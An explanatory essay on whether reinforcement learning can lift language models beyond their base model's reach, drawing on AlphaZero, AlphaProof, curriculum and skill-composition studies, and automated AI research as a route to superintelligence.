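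AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started from a network with random parameters and gave it only the rules. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then used a more general version, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each game. The opponents in the table include the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and AlphaGo Master, a version of AlphaGo that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

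| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses |
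| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |

The short training times are a little misleading, because AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) just to generate games, which over nine hours adds up to about five years of computing on one chip.

AlphaGo Master is the most useful comparison for language models. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it still became much better than the people it had first imitated. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, which suggests that the human start may have held Master back somewhat, but Master also relied on hand-designed features, so its loss can't be attributed to the human games alone.

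DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict expert moves. The copy predicted them better than the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders late in training, although human beginners meet this capturing pattern early.

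### How the loop works

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each use a single network with parameters θ. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move (p) and an estimate of the final result (v).

To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. This consists of many simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

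Q + w · P · √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The weight w scales the second term, which is large for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has seldom tried. This term also grows as the search tries other moves, so the search can still try an unlikely move eventually.

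When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the search tree, the network estimates its value, and the search averages that estimate into the value of each move that led there. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move and AlphaZero ran 800.

The search counts how often it tried each move. Dividing each count by the total gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually much better than p because the search takes account of what might happen several moves later. The program picks its move using π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

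Each position from the game becomes a training example, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the network's estimate of the result. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to immediately pick the moves that it previously needed a search to find. The third discourages large parameters, and c controls how strongly.

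Suppose the network gives a piece sacrifice a probability of 2%. The search examines the moves that follow, finds that they lead to strong positions, and uses 60% of its simulations on the sacrifice. Training then moves the network's probability from 2% towards 60%. In similar positions, the search can then start with the sacrifice and use its simulations to explore what comes after it.

Researchers call search a policy-improvement step because it turns the network's move probabilities into better ones. In AlphaGo Zero, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time, so with a gap of over 2,000 points, the network without search would almost never win.

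Ordinary RLVR has no equivalent of AlphaZero's search, which gives the network a target for every position that is usually better than its own choice, even when the position comes from a lost game. In RLVR, the model writes complete answers, and if they all fail on a problem, it learns nothing from that problem. A long chain of thought can partly substitute for search, since the model can try an approach and abandon it, but nothing ensures that the model then learns from a better answer than it would have given anyway.

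### Why the gains did not run out

AlphaZero's starting network had almost no skill for training to bring out. A player choosing at random among 35 legal moves, roughly the number in a typical chess position, would play a particular series of 40 good moves about once in 10^62 games. AlphaZero played 44 million games, so training took it far beyond anything its starting network could have found in a realistic number of samples.

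AlphaZero could learn without human games because it could improve gradually from random play. When two random players meet at Go, one of them wins, so there is something to learn from the very first game. The program plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does, and it keeps winning about half of its games however strong it gets. In RLVR, the update on a problem is also largest when half of the attempts succeed, but somebody has to keep finding problems of the right difficulty.

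Starting from random parameters also helped, because the untrained network gave no move a much higher probability than the others, so the search gave all of them a reasonable chance. Training later concentrated the probabilities on fewer moves. To counteract this, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a quarter of the total weight. Any legal move might then be tried, and the search could still reject it if it turned out badly.

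Finally, the rules of the game always give the correct winner, and they give the search the exact position each move leads to. If the scoring had contained a mistake, millions of practice games might have taught the program to exploit it instead of playing well. The ceiling on skill in Go is perfect play, which is set by the game and doesn't depend on what the network knew at the start.

### From board games to experience in general

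The best-known argument for extending this approach is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating humans can make an AI system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of them, because human data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies and the best of it is running out. They want AI systems to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting and observing what happens. This experience becomes more advanced as the system improves, whereas an improving system soon outgrows any fixed method of generating synthetic data.

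They mainly object to rewards based on human opinion. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, a system trained on those scores can't learn to propose experiments that are better than the expert realises. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as the measured strength of a new material or a student's exam results. People can still supply such rewards, for example by tasting a cake and reporting on it, which gives better information than judging the recipe.

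They make a similar point about reasoning. A system trained to reproduce expert thinking from 300 years ago would have explained the physical world in Newtonian terms, and more practice at thinking that way would not have led it to quantum mechanics. People reached it by running experiments whose results contradicted their assumptions.

This is a good argument about the human-data limit, but it doesn't address the elicitation ceiling. A grounded reward can score a strategy highly even if no human would have valued it, but only after the system has tried it. Yue and colleagues argue that language models rarely try anything far from what pretraining made likely. Silver and Sutton accept that reliance on human data has led researchers to neglect exploration. They expect better methods to come, but they do not yet have one that would drive exploration in language as search and noise did in Go.

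Supporters also disagree about where to begin. One option is to start with a language model and use reinforcement learning to take it past the people it imitated, as happened with AlphaGo Master. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* is compatible with this option. It expresses the hope of combining AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth that systems got from human data, and its examples include DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a language model.

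Sutton now favours building agents that learn from their own experience and not from people, and he has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to do this. According to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and both founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their reason seems to be what they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs constant correction. Data from a model or simulator contains its source's approximations, and training on that data can't correct them.

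If this is right, it also limits what we can learn from AlphaZero about the rest of the world. A Go simulator is exact. A reply to *Planning in LLMs* observes that nothing about Go lies outside its tree of possible games, so a program can acquire new data just by computing more of the tree. Text has no such tree, which is one source of the objection that a closed loop can't produce new knowledge.

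Starting without human text has its own difficulty. *Planning in LLMs* notes that a language model with random parameters produces gibberish, and nobody could usefully rank one string of gibberish above another. An agent that acts in the world might get around this by learning to predict what it will observe next, which provides feedback even when it earns no reward. But it would have to learn a great deal this way before it could attempt a proof or write a program, and a language model gets much of that from pretraining.

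Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Investors take the idea seriously, but their funding is not evidence about whether the method will work outside games.

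### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, is probably the closest anyone has come to AlphaZero in a language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a proof checker. A board position corresponds to a list of what the proof has established so far and what it still has to show, and a move corresponds to a tactic, a short piece of text that carries out one step. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search uses both much as AlphaZero's does.

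Before reinforcement learning began, the network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

Mathematics has no single starting position, like Go's empty board, from which self-play could reach everything else, so AlphaProof needed a supply of problems. A version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on its successes.

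One result from this training bears directly on the elicitation ceiling. The final version could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations per problem, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the weaker model caught up when it had enough attempts. Simulations in a tree search differ from independent attempts, and an even larger budget might have closed the gap. Still, search ought to make it easier for the earlier versions to catch up, so this is good evidence that long training can extend what a system can reach in practice.

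For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. According to an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, relayed by Rute (2024) in an online discussion among Lean users, AlphaProof might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. A copy of the network trains on the variants and the target together until it proves the target or runs out of time.

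This is an attractive answer to the problem of silent groups, since the system can practise on easier relatives until the target comes within reach. The scores do rise:

| Method | Computing per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
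| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

(The IMO set leaves out geometry. The Putnam is a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates.)

But these figures do not separate the benefit of the variants from the benefit of more computing. Giving the search 360 times as much computing raised the IMO score by 10.5 points. Training on variants then used another 1,000 times as much and added 14.6 points. If search had kept improving at the same rate per tenfold increase, it would have gained about 12 points without further training. The gains from search might well have levelled off instead, but a fair test would give both methods the same amount of computing.

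At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and each solution then took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, which brought the result to the equivalent of a silver medal, one point short of gold. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes several language models that have since reached gold-medal level by writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, starting with a version of Gemini at the 2025 IMO.

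People disagree about whether AlphaProof is more like AlphaGo, which began with human examples, or AlphaZero, which didn't. Those who compare it to AlphaZero stress that it learned mainly from proofs it found itself. They think imitation only gets reinforcement learning started, and researchers can drop it once the learning works. The other side replies that AlphaProof's training used human mathematics throughout, in the pretraining text, the problems, and Lean's library of definitions and theorems.

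When DeepMind announced AlphaProof in 2024, it was unclear outside the company whether the system had also trained on human Lean proofs. Hubert and colleagues later reported that it had, and that steps from those proofs continued to make up 10% of every training batch during reinforcement learning. This makes AlphaProof more comparable to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaZero. Master combined AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm with initial training on human games, though unlike AlphaProof it did not need people to supply its problems. Master went on to beat the best professionals, so the resemblance does not count against starting from a language model. But because AlphaProof used human proofs, it can't show whether a system could learn mathematics without human examples. Testing that would require training a similar prover starting from random tactics.

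### How much carries over to language models

Self-play can work even when the number of possibilities is huge. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, gives about 10^47 possible positions for chess and 10^71 for shogi, and AlphaZero mastered both. Its shogi network chose from 11,259 possible outputs, within a factor of ten of a typical language model's vocabulary. Games are easier than language because the program can ignore illegal moves and every sequence of legal ones leads to a result, while most sequences of tokens do not.

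Pretraining makes sensible text likely, but it also narrows what a search can consider. AlphaZero's search includes every legal move, but AlphaProof can't list every tactic, so it samples some from its network and draws more in the parts of the tree it visits most. A tactic that the network practically never suggests will not get into the tree.

A version of the elicitation ceiling therefore remains, but it applies to each step rather than to the whole answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result for a verifier that checks every step shows that this makes a large difference. Lean doesn't provide that kind of check, because a valid step may still be useless. AlphaProof relies instead on its network's estimate of how much of the proof remains. The network learned to make this estimate from earlier successes, so it may be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of proof.

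Each attempt also takes much more computing time in language. While AlphaZero was learning chess, each chip produced a complete game about every four seconds. AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, over 40 times as many as AlphaZero used to generate its chess games, and the chips were much newer. Short problems in mathematics and programming still take little enough computing time to allow millions of attempts, but 44 million attempts at a task that takes one machine a day would need 120,000 machine-years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that some experience, such as drug trials, can't be sped up, and suggest that this may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

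Software can check formal proofs exactly and, less perfectly, programs with good tests, but it can't do the same for most of what people do with language. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only whether a proof is valid for a given formal statement, not whether that statement matches the original problem. On a sample of 50 IMO problems, AlphaProof's translator produced a correct formal version on the first try only 60% of the time. These errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem, but a proof of the wrong statement doesn't help someone who wanted the original proved.

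The automatic opponent that self-play provides may be the hardest thing to replace. AlphaProof instead used a scheduler that favoured problems the system had never tried or solved only some of the time. The scheduler gave low priority to problems the system always solved or always failed, and dropped statements it had disproved. This kept the difficulty about right while suitable problems lasted, but by the end of training only a fraction of the 80 million statements remained undecided. A Go program that plays itself can't run out of suitable opponents in this way. A language model would have the same advantage only if something kept producing new problems that were of the right difficulty and worth learning from.

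## The case that the ceiling rises with each round of training

If each round of training brings harder problems within reach, a language model may not need an opponent like AlphaZero's to keep improving. Even if one run of reinforcement learning only makes the model's existing skills more reliable, the model can then use each of those skills as a single step in a longer problem, and it may start to earn rewards on problems it once had almost no chance of solving.

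### The arithmetic of reliable parts

Suppose a problem takes 64 steps, the model gets each step right 80% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The chance of getting all 64 steps right is 0.8^64, or about 6 in 10 million. With groups of 16 answers, only about one group in 100,000 would contain a success, so training directly on this problem would waste computing time.

The model solves an eight-step block of the same problem 0.8^8 of the time, or about 17%, so about 95% of groups contain at least one success. If training on blocks raises the success rate to 99% per block, the model will solve eight in a row, and therefore the whole problem, 0.99^8 of the time, or about 92%. Before training, it would have needed about 1.6 million attempts, on average, to solve the whole problem once.

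The next round can treat the 64-step problem as a single block. If training raises the model's success rate on that block from 92% to 99%, the model will solve 512-step problems, which are eight blocks long, 92% of the time, and later rounds can repeat the process. Each round only sharpens what the model can already do, but it raises the ceiling by multiplying the length of problem the model can handle by eight. Each attempt also becomes eight times as long.

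The longer a task is, the more reliable each step needs to be, so longer problems leave plenty of room for training even when a model gets nearly every step right. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right will solve a 64-step problem 94% of the time but a 5,000-step problem less than 1% of the time. People who expect self-training to stall argue that a gain like this comes only once, because a model that performs every step reliably has nothing left to improve, but that argument doesn't account for longer tasks.

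The calculation understates how hard this is because it assumes that mistakes are independent, that something can check each block, and that a model that can do each block will also combine them.

### A proof for step-by-step computations

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, proved that a version of this idea works for semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a current state and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current one and the next input. For example, the state might be the last digit of a running total, and each input the next number to add. The model receives a starting state and T inputs, and must give the final state without knowing the rule in advance.

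Any stretch of a long computation of this kind is itself a shorter problem of the same kind. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that the base model has a reasonable chance of solving blocks of B steps, while its chance of solving all T steps may be exponentially small. They also assume a verifier that can check a guess about the state after any number of steps. Their procedure, AutoLearn.RL, works as follows:

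1. It cuts a long problem into blocks and samples the base model on the first block until the verifier confirms the state at the end. That state becomes the start of the second block, and the process continues to the end of the problem.
2. It picks at most one block from each long problem, favouring blocks that the models trained so far get wrong.
3. It samples the base model's worked solutions to these blocks, keeps those that end in the right state, and trains a new model on them.
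4. After several repetitions, it lets the trained models vote on each block and feeds each winning answer into the next block as its starting state.

The models vote because errors add up across blocks. If the error on each block is at most about 3%, a chain of eight blocks will be right at least three-quarters of the time. A vote among mediocre models can get the error that low if each one trained on the others' mistakes.

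In the 64-step example, the base model would need about six attempts per block, or 48 short attempts for all eight blocks. Those 48 attempts use as many steps as six full-length attempts, compared with the 1.6 million full-length attempts needed to solve the problem directly. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of verifier calls for the whole procedure grows as

d/ε + (T/B) · d · C_ans + d · C_seq

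Here d measures how complicated the possible rules are, and ε is the error allowed in the final model. The base model reaches the right state at the end of a block with probability at least 1/C_ans, and gets every state in the block right with probability at least 1/C_seq. The formula doesn't include the base model's success rate on the full problem. Rajaraman and colleagues call this coverage expansion. The result doesn't contradict Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's barrier, which applies when the verifier marks only whole answers.

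The assumptions are strong. The next state must depend only on the current state and the next input, with no randomness, and the same rule must apply at every step. The trained model must work this way too, which rules out ordinary transformers, the networks behind language models, because each of their steps uses all the preceding text. The base model must also reach the minimum success rate on every possible block, including blocks that start from states that arise only late in a long computation.

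The procedure also combines the blocks itself, using built-in rules for where to divide the problem and how to pass an answer from one block to the next, so the model only has to learn the blocks. The theorem shows that reliable blocks can make a long problem efficient to solve, but not that a language model would learn to combine them.

### What the order of problems can buy

A curriculum can help even without splitting problems into parts. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that only chooses which of its existing problems to train on next, concentrating on those it still gets wrong. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this reduces the number of answers the learner has to sample from about dC/ε to about dC + d/ε, where ε is the target error and C is large when correct full solutions are rare. If C is 1,000 and ε is 1%, the number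 of samples falls from about 100,000d to about 1,100d.

That is a large reduction, but it still leaves C. If a correct solution turns up once in 1.6 million attempts, choosing the order of the problems doesn't make the first success any easier to find, so the learner needs easier versions of the problem.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, calculated how much training on easier versions of a problem first can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose the base model has to choose correctly among 10 options at each of six steps and picks at random. It finds the full solution about once in a million attempts. If it first learns the one-step version, then the two-step version and so on, each stage takes only about 10 attempts, or 60 in total. In general, L stages that each take C attempts can replace a direct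 search that takes C^L attempts.

The easier versions can be problems that need fewer steps, or the full problem with part of a known solution that shrinks from stage to stage, as in Beliaev's method. Staging stops helping if one stage is nearly as hard as the whole problem, because that stage takes nearly as much computation as a direct search. The proofs assume that the base model gives every permitted option a similar probability. A real model may give a wrong option a much higher probability than the right one, and the stage with that choice would then take far more computation.

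### Whether language models learn to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a language model can learn to combine functions itself. They used 25 small functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of each function and had it write out predictions of the output. They then trained the model on its correct predictions with the code removed, so it had to learn what each name meant.

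In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. Some versions trained on single functions and others on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). For comparison, one version used rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the model's correct answers and trains it to imitate them. The tests combined functions that the model had not practised in the second stage.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
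|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two nested functions, with no deeper nesting in training, raised the model's accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the two models' pass@k. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, the model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. The trained model had therefore passed the elicitation ceiling at that budget on many of the harder problems. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed such gains because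 they trained and tested on problems that base models could already solve.

The ability to combine also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned only the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions, with none on Countdown, raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of string functions in the training raised it to 35%. A model with the string training but without the Countdown basics failed completely.

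Reinforcement learning may have achieved part of this result by restoring a general skill that the first stage of training had suppressed, rather than by teaching a new one. More than half of the starting model's failures on compositions of three functions came from ignoring the composition, for example by working through only one function. Llama had probably seen plenty of nested function calls in pretraining, but it had just finished training on single functions, which may have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this kind of error.

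In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that practice on single steps could teach models to solve multi-step problems that had been out of reach. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on four unfamiliar systems of calculation, including ones based on a Rubik's cube and the wheels of a cipher machine. All 12,800 training problems needed a single operation, while the 800 test problems needed two to five. Wang and colleagues counted a problem as out of reach if the starting model failed all 128 attempts, and as solvable if the trained model succeeded in at least 12.5% of its attempts. After training, 22.6% of the out-of-reach problems became solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%.

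They explain this with the same arithmetic as above. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time. In the trained models, the product of the success rates on individual steps predicted success on the full problem well.

But 128 is a small number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, yet it would solve the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues' example would count as sharpening under one of Yue and colleagues' higher limits on attempts.

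Single-step training probably worked for Wang and colleagues and failed for Yuan and colleagues because their models started with different weaknesses. Applying one operation repeatedly along an expression is familiar from ordinary arithmetic, so the main obstacle for Wang and colleagues' model may have been errors in individual steps. Yuan and colleagues' model mostly failed to combine the functions, and getting better at each function couldn't fix that.

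Other experiments suggest that models usually need practice at combining skills. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to update data structures, such as lists and trees. Training on single insertions gave only marginal gains on sequences of insertions, and training on single insertions and deletions gave little or no gain on sequences that mixed the two. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single changes. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate skills but in almost all cases failed when a problem needed two of them together.

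So models don't always combine skills they have learned to use reliably, and each round of training probably has to include some problems that combine them. Such problems can take little work to make. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes linking two existing problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 40% accuracy when trained on the original problems and 69% when trained on linked pairs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 58% to 78%.

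The combined problems also have to be easy enough to begin with. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped only if the model had already trained on worked examples of two-calculation chains. Without those examples, the model gained nothing, even though it could do each calculation separately. *Select and Improve* describes this finding as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A plausible explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes solved, whereas a model that starts with chains of three may never earn a reward.

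The structure of a solution matters as well as the number of its parts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models learning Countdown and found that they mastered solutions that divide the work evenly earlier than long, lopsided ones. Some lopsided forms remained unreliable even compared with other solutions of the same depth.

### New steps built from old ones

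Training in these experiments might only have made familiar steps reliable and strung them together. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked for steps the model had not seen before. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar whose rules replace one piece of text with another. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The pretraining data applied only one rule at a time.

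Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a string to a target symbol within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time would exceed this limit on the harder problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 14 of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could check how the model did this. It had learned to merge rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Merged rules were rare at first but became more common than single ones after about 12,500 training iterations. By the end, most uses of merged rules repeated ones from earlier in training. This is close to the evidence needed to show that the ceiling rises, because the model had turned a sequence of steps into a single step it could use in new problems.

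Rejection fine-tuning also produced merged rules, but many more of its shortcuts were invalid. It trains the model to imitate everything in a successful answer, including a bad step that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes and failures on the same problem, so a step that appears more often in the failures becomes less likely.

The pretrained model failed the hardest problems partly because of the length limit, and with more room it might have solved some of them one rule at a time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new procedure than that it can solve problems the pretrained model never could. Merged rules emerged only when pretraining had given the model suitable chains of reductions to compress. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained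 model found compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024, and its shortcuts also worked with new variables.

Evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. ProRL's developers argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning can solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Other researchers' tests support a modest version of this claim. On MATH-Beyond, both versions of ProRL solved a few of the problems their base model had failed, and the second, with more training, solved slightly more. These gains are far smaller than the eightfold gain per round in the arithmetic example.

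ProRL also lost more solvable problems than it gained in Wu and colleagues' counts. Such losses do more damage over many rounds than in a single run, because later rounds rely on skills that earlier ones made reliable. Wang and colleagues saw similar losses on a smaller scale, when some of their Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had previously mastered.

### Whether recombination is just elicitation

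Sceptics can reply that recombining old skills is a form of elicitation. In the 64-step example, the base model could already perform every step, and it gave the complete solution a probability of about 6 in 10 million. Training only sharpened the model's output distribution by raising that probability.

This reply defines elicitation so broadly that it covers almost any kind of learning. AlphaZero's untrained network could already make every legal move, so its rise to superhuman chess would count as elicitation too. If the ceiling is high enough to allow that, it is no reason to expect self-training to stall.

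The objection about steps that the base model practically never takes is more serious, since combining familiar steps won't supply a missing idea. Supporters of the rising ceiling can answer that new ideas are often combinations too, as the merged rules were. But a shortcut through a small grammar is very different from a new mathematical concept, and nobody has shown that such concepts arise in the same way. *OMEGA* gives some reason to doubt that they do, since accuracy on problems that required a different strategy from the ones in training stayed near zero in most settings, even after reinforcement learning.

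Researchers have proposed several tests for whether training creates a capability or elicits one the model already had. In the simplest, Wang and colleagues check only whether a model went from never solving a problem to solving it often, but the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. Yuan and colleagues compare pass@k separately at each level of difficulty, because an average over a whole benchmark can hide gains on a few hard problems. This is an improvement, but it still can't distinguish a solution the base model finds once in 100,000 attempts from one it would never find.

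Comparing a model's success on whole problems with its success on the individual steps helps show whether training did more than make the steps more reliable. If the base model's success rate on whole problems is close to the product of its success rates on the steps, it can already combine them, and training only has to make them more reliable. This seems to describe Wang and colleagues' Qwen models, whose results were already close to the product before training. If the base model's success rate is far below the product, it isn't combining the steps properly, and training that closes the gap has taught it more than reliability.

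Abdulsalam and colleagues' approach is the most convincing. They can call a procedure new because it never appeared as a single step in pretraining, and they can check that it is valid and that the model reuses it. But their approach requires complete knowledge of the pretraining data and a mechanical way to check each step, and neither is available for a large model writing ordinary mathematics.

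### Problems without checkable parts

The argument for a rising ceiling is strongest for long calculations and for programs whose parts have their own tests, because each part is right or wrong regardless of the rest. Some problems have no such parts. For example, a computer rejects a password guess with seven of the eight characters right just as it rejects any other wrong guess. Rajaraman and colleagues note that for problems without structure, the work required grows exponentially with length for any algorithm.

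More often a problem has parts, but nobody can check them separately or say in advance what they are. A difficult theorem might follow easily from three smaller results, but a proof checker can't identify them. In a research project, the question, method and measurements may all look sensible for months before the results show that one was a mistake.

If a project depends on ten decisions and a model gets each one right one time in five, the whole project succeeds about once in 10 million attempts. When each attempt takes weeks, those successes are too rare for the model to learn from. If something could check each decision separately, the model would need only about 50 tries.

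Even steps that can be checked individually can be hard to combine. He et al. included a task that required models to work along several branches and then merge the results. The accuracy of models trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the problems got longer. Models trained on the whole task did much better, but their accuracy also dropped sharply with length, even though the individual steps were easy.

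Repeated training can still help with such problems by making the routine work reliable, so that a project fails only because of its few difficult decisions. But if those decisions can't be checked before the project ends, the model learns to make them better only from complete successes, and it may never sample enough of those. The ceiling would then rise quickly in areas such as calculation and well-tested programming, and much more slowly in work where the important choices can't be checked along the way.

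## The case that automated research can go around the ceiling

A ceiling on what reinforcement learning can do with a base model applies only while developers keep using that model. Some researchers expect AI to take over the work of building new AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. If they can do the rest of the research too, they could cause an intelligence explosion without any model exceeding its own base model. They would need to be good enough researchers to build a better base model, which further training can turn into better researchers.

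### Routes to a better model

The elicitation ceiling applies to some of the ways an AI researcher could improve AI and not to others:

| Route | What changes | Does the ceiling apply? |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | the current model's weights | yes |
| A better scaffold | the software around the model | mostly, because the weights stay the same |
| Better pretraining | the architecture or training method of the next base model | no, though the new model has a ceiling of its own |
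| Better data from outside | the text, simulations or measurements that the next model learns from | no |
| Training on the current model's outputs | the same, but with data from the RL-trained model | partly, because the outputs contain only what that model could reach |
| Better chips | the hardware | no, but new chips take years |

Better pretraining is the clearest way around the ceiling. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition fell about threefold each year for a decade. A company whose methods become three times as efficient can train the same model with a third of the computing, or use the full amount to train a stronger one.

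Training the next model on the current model's outputs is a mixed case. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem once in a thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning raises that to half. Developers can then collect millions of checked solutions and add them to the next model's pretraining text. If that model learns them well, it starts out solving about half of these problems, and its own reinforcement learning can begin with harder ones. This follows the argument that the ceiling rises with each round, except that each round trains a new network. The new network can be larger, and it can learn from several specialised models as well as the original human text, which should reduce the loss of variety that reinforcement learning often causes.

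This route has a known danger. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own raw outputs level off or get worse. They think the results could be much better if a model first uses extra computation to improve its outputs, for example by searching or reasoning at length, and the next model learns from the improved versions. AlphaZero's network learned from its search in the same way.

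### Self-improvement as one pathway among four

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, discuss how AI might get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they place at human level, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large organisations of people. They describe four pathways: scaling up computing, models and data; a change of paradigm, such as a new kind of architecture; large groups of AI agents working together; and recursive self-improvement. All four could happen at once and reinforce one another.

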